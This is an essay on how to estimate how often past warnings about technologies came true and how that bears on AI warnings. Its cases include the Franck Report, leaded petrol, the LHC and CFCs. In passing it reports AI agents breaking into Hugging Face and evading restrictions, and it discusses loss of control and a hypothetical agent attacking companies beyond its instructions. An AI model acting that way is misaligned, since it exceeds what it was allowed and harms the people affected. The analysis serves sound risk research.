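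Merging a mild version of a warning with an extreme one does at least as much damage. The acid rain entry in Hansen and Tickner's list had this fault, and the same mistake is easy to make with the claim that AI will displace workers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. They also cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment. So the warning that some writers will lose work to AI has already come true, but the warning of a large fall in employment across the economy has not.

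Suppose ten past technologies each prompted a mild warning and an extreme one, and seven of the mild warnings and one of the extreme warnings came true. The base rate is 70% for mild warnings and 10% for extreme ones. Pooling all twenty warnings gives 40%, which is wrong for both kinds. Someone who counts a technology's warnings as true if either came true gets at least 70%, and may then apply that figure to human extinction. A sceptic can make the opposite error and use the 10% to dismiss fears of ordinary harm.

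The hardest mistake to detect from outside is writing the profile after seeing which cases it lets in. Even with all five entries fixed, a compiler can choose to require or ignore each feature, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible subsets of cases. If the compiler can also change the entries, each of the four two-way features has three options (one answer, the other, or ignore it) and the route to harm has five, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 405 possible subsets. In a short list of cases, many of these subsets would be empty or identical, but the compiler would still have plenty to choose from.

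The choice need not be dishonest. A person worried about AI might notice that the nanotechnology warning fits the loss-of-control profile and lowers the rate. They might then object that AI systems exist and self-replicating nanomachines never did, and add "the technology already exists" as a sixth feature. This could be a good feature, but if they thought of it only after seeing the inconvenient case, nobody can tell whether they would have thought of it had the nanotechnology warning proved true.

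It helps to write the profile, date it and give it to someone else before looking at the list of past cases. The compiler should also specify then which features a past case must share and which it may lack. If the compiler later finds another good feature, they can add it and publish the rate both with and without it.

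## Who is giving the warning

The first feature on the coding sheet is whether a warning comes from a builder. The physicists who warned about the atomic bomb they were making were builders. So was Thomas Edison when he attacked a rival's electrical system, and few people would give the two warnings the same weight. A compiler therefore needs some extra lines under "builder":

- Role: builder, independent scientist, official, campaigner or competitor.
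- Number: one person or many.
- Financial interest: yes if the people giving the warning stand to gain or lose money from the technology.
- Direction: whether the warning goes against that interest or in line with it.

### Rules for coding the warner

The argument for giving builders their own category is that they see evidence nobody else has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the data on how fast AI is taking over AI research will exist only inside the companies doing that research. But people who know how a technology works may know little about the harm. A chemist who invents a fuel additive, for example, is an expert on engines but may not know how the additive affects children's brains. Independent scientists often study the harm itself, which is the reason to record them separately.

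Officials have access to data and a duty to speak, but they may warn too readily to avoid blame. Campaigners sometimes raise dangers that everyone else ignores, though they look for bad news and rarely publish good news. Competitors have a builder's knowledge but also a reason to exaggerate, so classifying them as builders without noting that reason would mix two very different kinds of evidence.

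The number of people who sign a warning matters less than it seems to. A thousand signatures make it unlikely that the warning reflects only one person's eccentric view, but the signatories may work together, read the same reports and sign because their colleagues did. The safest rule is to count a joint letter as one warning and record the number of signatures beside it.

It is useful to record a financial interest separately from the role because the interest can take away most of a warning's value without turning it into evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose that builders with nothing to gain would warn in 60% of the cases where the danger is real and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. Their warning is then 12 times as likely if the danger is real, and it raises a starting probability of 5% to about 39%. Now suppose that alarm also attracts investors, so builders still warn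 in 60% of the cases where the danger is real but also in 30% of the cases where it isn't. The same warning is then only twice as likely if the danger is real, and it raises 5% to less than 10%.

A warning that will cost the speaker money deserves more weight, since people seldom pay to raise a false alarm. But whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest depends on the response to it. A ban would hurt a large company, while a costly licence might help it by keeping out smaller rivals.

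Builders often disagree. If one worried builder is enough for a "yes", nearly every warning about a technology with a large workforce will qualify. Requiring a majority would be stricter, but it takes a survey, and hardly any past case has one. A workable compromise is to classify the warning by who gave it and note separately whether other builders of similar standing publicly rejected it. Both groups need the same check for financial interest.

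### Mazur's finding on sources

The best evidence that the source matters comes from Mazur's study of 31 health warnings, 18 of which he judged valid. A reputable scientific source was the clearest sign that a warning was true. Warnings in news stories proved true more than twice as often when they came from scientists working in the normal way at recognised institutions as when they came from government officials or citizen advocates.

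This ratio doesn't fix the rate for scientists, since 90% against 43% would satisfy it and so would 50% against 20%. The overall total narrows the range. Suppose that all 31 warnings came either from such scientists or from officials and advocates, that scientists gave *n* of them, and that a share *p* of the scientists' warnings were true. The others were then true less than half as often, so:

18 < *np* + (31 − *n*) × *p*/2, which gives *p* > 36/(31 + *n*).

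Rounded up to whole warnings, the lowest rates that fit are these:

| Warnings from scientists | Fewest of them that can have been true | True warnings among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| 16 | 13 (81%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

These are limits calculated from the ratio and the total, and Mazur's own counts may be higher. Keeping only the scientists' warnings raises the rate from 58% to at least 75% for any of these splits. That minimum would be lower if some warnings came from other kinds of sources, such as journalists or scientists who bypassed the usual channels.

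The difference between 13 true warnings out of 16 and 5 out of 15 is probably more than luck. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred tries. But Mazur tested several possible hallmarks, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by accident.

Applying the result to AI is a bigger problem. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a seminar that Mazur gave at the research institute Resources for the Future, lists asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays and mercury pollution among his cases. Scientists can study hazards like these by examining patients or exposing rats to them. They can't do that with a catastrophe that has never happened, so if scientists did well in Mazur's cases because they had such data, their advantage may not carry over to AI. His categories also have no obvious place for a company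 founder who publishes an essay about the dangers of his own product. Because his "valid" warnings include harms of any size, the 75% figure is not an estimate of how often scientists are right about disasters.

### Who warned about AI in 2026

Three documents from 2026 are enough to classify who is giving the AI warning. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that growth. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The statement gives no date and describes no particular catastrophe.

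In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

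Chan and colleagues published their paper the same month. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They examine the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that improve AI compress years of progress into months or less. They think the resulting loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation where Chan works, mentions the risk that such systems "irreversibly escape human control". Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they present an explosion as a possibility that governments should prepare for.

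| | Employees' letter | Amodei's essay | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Builders | Builder and company head | Mostly builders, with economists, a philosopher and policy researchers |
| Number | 1,171 | 1 | 22 |
| Financial interest | Yes | Yes | Yes for some, no for others |
| Direction | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed for those with an interest |

Four of the 22 authors list an AI company as an employer: Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the economist Anton Korinek, who is at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, but she signed the July letter as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. A coder who relied on the paper's list of affiliations would have recorded her as independent in the third column.

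Song, Pachocki and Clark signed the letter and helped write the paper, and Amodei signed the letter before borrowing its title for his essay. The people behind the three documents overlap and have much the same information, so a compiler who entered the documents as three separate warnings would count some people twice.

The signatories also disagree about what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. This dispute is about the remedy, so it doesn't belong on the line for builders who reject the warning.

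Yann LeCun does belong there. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and he has long argued that fears of AI taking over are misplaced and that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (a Romanian report on the "godfathers of AI" and their fear of a dangerous "explosion") notes that LeCun did not help write the September paper. His absence proves little, but his public statements are enough to code the builders as divided. LeCun has an interest too, because he left Meta to start a company developing a different kind of AI.

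### Does the alarm serve the companies?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about AI because they profit from doing so. One version of the charge is that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the view that Amodei's essay is "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", although Alberto chooses to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had already read an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a positioning statement.

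Another version is that slowing everyone down protects whoever is ahead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei's own argument gives this version some support, since he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Because his proposal is designed to cost the company little, it is weak evidence that he is sincere.

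The companies can reply to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders would have to check how much it gave up. OpenAI's sacrifice was more visible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training its own models. A company also seems unlikely to attract customers by telling them that its agents broke into another company.

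Still, both companies have been careful about how far they go. In its response to the July letter, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions let both companies keep building and selling AI, so "mixed" is a fairer entry for each of them than "against interest".

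The better reply is that people without a stake in the companies give the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit, and several of their co-authors are academic AI researchers. They may have other reasons to lean towards alarm, since some nonprofits depend on donors who share the worry, but a stock market listing doesn't explain their views. If a compiler deletes every company employee from the record, the builder entry for AI is still "yes". The charge is a good reason to give the company heads' warnings less weight, but it does little to weaken the warning itself.

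### Four past warnings

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". Shortly afterwards, Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a huge scale. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, meaning about 10%, and Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it may kill you. That summer Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible.

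In June 1945 Szilard and six other scientists on the bomb project, in a committee chaired by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race, and that secrecy would not preserve the American lead for long. They had little to gain financially. They were right about this, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and an arms race followed. Their deeper fear was a nuclear war that would destroy cities on both sides, which has not happened but still could.

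Edison's warning served his commercial interest. His company sold direct current, and George Westinghouse was winning customers with alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances. In 1888 Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations. Edison wrote in an article the next year that burying the wires would not make high-voltage alternating current safe, and that he would like to prohibit it. He may well have believed this. Overhead wires were killing people in New York, so the mild warning that alternating current could kill was true, but the stronger warning that no precaution could make it safe enough for general use was false.

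The warning about leaded petrol came from independent scientists, and the technology's builders wrongly rejected it. Oil companies had begun adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and in 1924 several workers who handled the additive died. At a government conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard argued that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. Henderson predicted that the harm would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the additive, defended it by washing his hands in it in front of reporters, although he had recently needed time off to recover from lead poisoning. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, but decades of research later showed that lead from petrol had damaged children's brains across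 the world.

A false warning about trains from some Victorian doctors shows that respectable experts can't always be trusted. In the 1860s and 1870s, these doctors speculated in medical journals that the shaking and speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, perhaps with no sign of illness until a violent outburst in the carriage. Newspapers eagerly took up the idea. The doctors had no obvious financial interest and used the normal channels of their profession.

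| Warning | Builder | Novel | Irreversible | Route to harm | Time horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the atomic bomb will start an arms race (1945) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse | Within 20 years | True |
| Alternating current cannot be made safe for general use (1889) | Yes, a competitor | No | No | Accident | Within 20 years | False |
| Leaded petrol will poison the public (1925) | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect | Within 20 years | True |
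| Railway travel will cause madness (1860s) | No | Yes | No | Side effect | Within 20 years | False |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lead poisoning was an ancient disease, but the slow poisoning of whole cities through the air counts as new because the rule for novelty includes the size of the harm. The arms race counts as irreversible because the arsenals still exist after eighty years.

The Franck Report matches the warning about loss of control on every feature except the route to harm. But in these four cases, knowing whether a warning came from the technology's builders doesn't help separate true warnings from false ones, since one of the two builders' warnings proved true and so did one of the other two. If Edison's mild claim replaced his strong one, both builders' warnings would count as true. Biologists' warnings in the 1970s about their own work on recombinant DNA (genetic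 material combined from different organisms) would add a third builders' case.

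## Whether the harm is new and whether it can be undone

To classify a harm as novel or not, a coder must decide whether an earlier event caused the same harm. Two events can share a mechanism, a kind of damage or a scale without sharing all three. Leaded petrol, for instance, caused lead poisoning, which was already known, on a new scale.

Seven past warnings are enough to show how much depends on this choice. Four were described earlier, about the nuclear arms race, alternating current, leaded petrol and railway madness. The other three are that an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, that a particle collider could create a black hole that swallows the Earth, and that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. The ozone warning proved true and the other two false.

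| A harm counts as new if | Warnings that qualify | True |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of damage is new | Burning atmosphere, black hole | 0 of 2 |
| The mechanism is new, whatever the damage | The same two, plus ozone and railway madness | 1 of 4 |
| The mechanism has never done damage on this scale (the coding sheet's rule) | The same four, plus leaded petrol and the arms race | 3 of 6 |

The thinning of the ozone layer fails the strictest rule because it harms people mainly through familiar diseases such as skin cancer. The arms race qualifies only because of its scale. Navies had raced to build battleships before the First World War, but no earlier race had produced weapons that could each destroy a city. The rates mean little in themselves, because these seven cases are not a fair sample. But changing the rule raises the share of true warnings from zero to a half, even though the verdict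 on each warning stays the same.

The claim that AI will escape control and wipe out humanity is new under all three rules. A man-made pandemic is new only in scale, since plagues have killed people and attackers have released germs before. A compiler looking for past cases that match the misuse claim will therefore get a different list under each rule.

The best reason to match warnings on novelty is that people who warn of a new harm have no incidents to count. In 1889 anyone could count the people whom overhead wires had killed in New York, but the chemists who warned in 1974 that the ozone layer would thin had to work from theory. People who warn of an AI catastrophe are in the same position. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, Price (2023) points out that nobody can learn about novel risks by trial and error, and recommends listening to experts instead.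 Warnings of familiar harms can't show whether experts are good at judging novel risks.

The objection to coding whether a harm is new is that almost every harm is new if the coder describes it in enough detail, such as the first death from a live wire on a particular Manhattan street. A harm described as broadly as "a machine hurts people" has never been new in modern times. Leaving the technology's name out of the description helps, but a coder can still make a harm count as new by adding a few more victims to the description. One way to prevent this is to decide in advance that an earlier event counts as the same size if it did at least a tenth of the damage.

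### Permanence, scale and withdrawal

The size of a harm doesn't determine whether anyone could undo it within a human lifetime. The Great Depression did enormous damage, but most economies recovered within about ten years. The extinction of a rare snail is permanent, though few people would notice it.

Deaths are hard to classify because every death is permanent. If a single death made a harm irreversible, the warning about alternating current would count as irreversible, and so would nearly every other safety warning. The coding sheet therefore counts deaths as irreversible harm only when they occur on a large scale. This makes the irreversibility feature depend partly on the size of the harm, which is a good reason to keep the separate line for size.

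People can also easily confuse a harm that nobody can undo with a technology that nobody can withdraw. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021, but ending sales did nothing for adults whose brains the lead had damaged in childhood. Conversely, once a company publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies, but banks can refund many of the people whom scammers cheat with the model's help. A coder should therefore not treat "we can always switch it off" as proof that the harm is reversible, because that claim is about the technology.

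### Why permanent harms matter more for a decision

Suppose two warnings each have a 5% chance of being true. Either harm would cost 20 units a year, and preventing it would cost 10 units now. If people can stop the first harm after a year by paying 10 units then, the expected cost of waiting is 5% of 30, or 1.5 units, which is less than the cost of prevention. If the second harm can't be stopped and lasts for fifty years, the expected cost of waiting is 5% of 1,000, or 50 units. Prevention is then the better choice, even though the second warning is no more likely to be true and the harm is no greater in any one year.

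Precautions can also cause permanent harm. When regulators delay a good medicine, people can die waiting for it, and a fair calculation includes those deaths.

Price's title sums up the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at closer to 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

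One objection is that this would forbid almost anything that somebody claims could cause a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but those estimates come largely from the people giving the warning, and the purpose of studying past warnings is to learn how far to trust such people.

The principle also affects what base rate to expect. Someone who speaks up whenever the chance of a catastrophe reaches 1% could give a hundred well-judged warnings and see no catastrophe follow 99 of them. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, notes that emergency departments accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A low base rate for warnings of grave, permanent harm therefore doesn't prove that the people who gave them had poor judgement, though a sceptic is still entitled to start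 from it.

### The observation limit

Nobody has seen a warning of human extinction come true, but nobody would be left to see it if one had. The observed share of such warnings that came true would therefore be zero however dangerous the technologies had been.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out this effect mainly for natural disasters. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given stretch of the past, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, only 50 have an eruption in their past:

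0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

The survivors would put the chance at 9% when it was really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate based on history alone deserves no confidence if the event would certainly have killed everyone.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. If 1,000 worlds each receive one warning of extinction and 30% of the warnings are true, people on 300 worlds die and people on the other 700 all record a false alarm. If only 1% of the warnings were true, people on 990 worlds would record the same thing.

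Some philosophers doubt that survival is as uninformative as this suggests. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome. On this view, surviving after warnings of a catastrophe is some evidence that the danger was small.

This objection seems sound, but it doesn't help the sceptic much, because so few warnings of extinction have been tested. Only two of the seven cases here, the burning atmosphere and the black hole, threatened everyone alive. If 30% of such warnings were true, people would still survive two of them about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). Survival alone could rule out a serious risk only after many more such warnings.

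Another reply is that people survive lesser disasters and near misses and can learn from them. For example, geologists can count small craters to estimate how often larger objects strike. Ćirković and colleagues accept that this can reduce the error in principle. But they say that it is unclear at what size the extrapolation should start, and that averages over long periods hide changes in the number of objects.

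A technological harm may have no smaller version to count. For example, nobody could learn from ordinary fires whether a bomb would set the whole atmosphere alight. Near misses also need interpretation, and a record of small incidents is useful only to someone who already has a theory of how they grow into large ones. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one person could say that AI agents had shown how a loss of control begins, and another could say that people stopped them and nobody died.

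### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 physicists working on the American atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. Each reaction would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and start more reactions, until the fire spread around the world. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, called such a fire "the ultimate catastrophe" and said that Nazi slavery would be better than taking the chance.

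Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on whether the heated air would gain more energy than it lost. Hot air radiates energy, and the surrounding air is so transparent that most of this energy escapes without heating anything nearby. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test, although members of the Manhattan Project had done similar work earlier. When they were unsure of a value, they used the one that made ignition most likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At their closest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

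They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory repeated the analysis and found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Even if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), igniting it would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

Compton later gave a much less reassuring account. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through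 a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. A coder should not record three in a million as the physicists' estimate.

The case fits the definition of a warning poorly, because the discussion was secret and it is not clear that any of the physicists thought the disaster likely. It stays in the set because people often cite it alongside AI, but someone applying the definition strictly could reasonably leave it out.

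### The Large Hadron Collider and black holes

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring-shaped machine that smashes protons together. That year Walter Wagner, a former nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, sued to stop it, claiming that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A few scientists from outside particle physics had similar fears, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler and the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga.

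Physicists had been reassuring the public about colliders for years, but their reasons kept changing. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives this sequence:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might be able to, if space has hidden extra dimensions.
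- In 2003, a group set up by CERN concluded that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists expect but have never observed.
- In 2004, a pioneer of that theory cast doubt on it, and CERN looked for an argument that did not depend on it.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) made the new argument. A five-member safety group then used it, along with older arguments, in its official review.

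The simplest of the older arguments was that the Earth had already survived many similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) strike the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of these collisions had taken place on Earth, compared with about 10¹⁷ planned in each of the LHC's two main detectors. That is equivalent to roughly a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

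This comparison has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano closed the gap by supposing that the physicists' other reassurances were wrong and considering black holes that never evaporate and carry no electric charge, so that ordinary matter hardly slows them. How fast such a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), growth inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system will last. If it is over about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, but astronomers can see such stars that are more than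 a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possibility in the model.

The argument from dense stars also avoids most of the observation limit, because astronomers on Earth would have survived the loss of a distant white dwarf. The Earth's own survival is weaker evidence, and Ćirković and colleagues criticised the safety group for relying on the age of the solar system.

The people who did this work were not independent of CERN. Ellis and colleagues describe the 2003 panel as independent experts, but CERN's managers drew the 2008 group from the laboratory's own theorists. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the same author as the 2017 study, traces all five members to CERN's Theory Division, although a revised version of their review lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, only under a Moscow institute. Mangano belonged to the 2008 group, which relied on his own paper, and Giddings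 was expecting a visiting position at CERN. In 2010 John Ellis, another member, called such safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, but Johnson takes the remark as a sign that the research started from its result.

CERN could reply that it had few qualified outsiders to ask, because about half the world's particle physicists use its machines, but that would still leave it relying on insiders. The experts could also make ordinary mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the error.

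Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters for very small risks. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, then:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

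The risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument for safety is mistaken. A second argument without the same weaknesses would lower the risk, so the work on dense stars was valuable even to people who already trusted the argument from Hawking radiation.

Even a sound calculation doesn't settle what risk is acceptable. Before an earlier American collider started up, one group of physicists derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that it would destroy the Earth, and called this safe. Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths, which he noted was a ceiling and not an estimate. He argued, by comparison with official policy on radiation, that the public should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Another group had said much weaker limits left a comfortable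 margin, but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without harm, and the warning counts as false.

### Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they were safe to handle, but nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet rays.

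The manufacturers called this an unproven theory, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the basic chemistry in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans two years later. But estimates of the eventual loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, then fell to 2–4% in 1984. Someone following the estimates that year might well have thought the scare was fading.

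In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this hole because their theory left out the reactions that cause it, which take place on particles in very cold polar clouds. Flights through the region in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was responsible. Governments agreed that year to cut CFC production, and later to end it.

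The warning was correct, since CFCs destroyed ozone worldwide, as Molina and Rowland had said. We don't know what would have happened with unlimited production, because governments acted. The harm only just counts as irreversible. United Nations scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066, some eighty years after the discovery of the hole, even though CFC production has almost ended.

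| Warning | Builder | Novel | Irreversible | Route to harm | Time horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere (1940s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accident | Within 20 years | False |
| The LHC could make a black hole that destroys the Earth (2008) | No | Yes | Yes | Accident | Within 20 years | False |
| CFCs will destroy the ozone layer (1974) | No | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Side effect | Later | True |

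A fire started by a bomb, or a black hole made by a collider, is better entered under "accident" than "own action". Although it would grow unaided, it would be a natural process that the machine set off, and the machine itself would not spread.

### What separated the true warning from the false ones

All three warnings were about harm that would be new and irreversible, so those two features can't explain why only one came true. The reaction of people with a stake in the technology can't explain it either, because both CERN's physicists and the CFC manufacturers dismissed the danger, and only the physicists were right.

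The warnings differ most clearly in how well the steps from the technology to the harm were supported. By 1974, each of the main steps in the ozone warning had some independent support. James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air on a voyage to the Antarctic, and laboratory experiments had shown that chlorine destroys ozone. The open question was how much ozone would be lost. The other two disasters each required a step that well-tested physics gave reason to doubt. Burning air would have had to gain energy faster than it lost it. A dangerous black hole would have had to last indefinitely and consume the Earth but not much denser stars.

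People could see part of this difference at the time. Anyone with access to the bomb calculations could see that the energy losses exceeded the gains, but the work was secret. Even James Conant, a senior official on the project, thought for a moment during the first test that the atmosphere had caught fire. The strongest argument that the LHC was safe appeared only in June 2008, a few months before the machine started. Anyone who trusted the assurances of 1999 or 2003 reached the right conclusion for reasons that CERN later had to replace. A careful reader in 1974 could have judged the mechanism of ozone loss sound but could not have foreseen the Antarctic hole.

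This test comes from three cases with known verdicts, so it should be tried on others before anyone relies on it. It gives a mixed result for AI. There is already evidence for some steps towards a loss of control, since AI agents have got around restrictions and broken into outside systems. The step from there to a catastrophe that people cannot stop rests mostly on forecasts of what later systems will be able to do. Physicists could check the warning about a burning atmosphere against a well-tested theory of how hot air loses energy, but AI researchers have no theory of that quality to confirm or rule out the last step.

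## Whether the technology acts by itself or people misuse it

A car can cause harm through three of the four routes on the coding sheet: misuse, accident and side effect. It can't cause harm through the fourth, its own action, because it doesn't start driving or build more cars on its own.

Researchers divide the risks of AI in much the same way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides them into misuse, mistakes, structural risks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. These correspond roughly to misuse, accidents, side effects and own action. The paper groups together risks that call for similar defences. Ordinary testing can greatly reduce mistakes, for example, because no adversary is trying to cause them.

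Defences against one route can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants to hurt people. They think better techniques could avoid this in principle, but for now it is a good reason to keep the two kinds of warning separate.

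### Coding a harm that takes more than one route

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal one company's customer list, and the agent goes on to break into forty other companies that the criminal never mentioned. A coder can choose between misuse and own action by making two substitutions:

- Replace the criminal with a well-meaning user. If the harm could still reach the size in the warning, enter "own action".
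- Replace the agent with one that does exactly what its user says. If the harm could still reach that size, enter "misuse".

A warning about the attacks on the forty companies goes under own action, because an agent that attacks companies without being told to could also do so during a legitimate task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A warning about the stolen list goes under misuse, because an obedient agent would also have stolen it.

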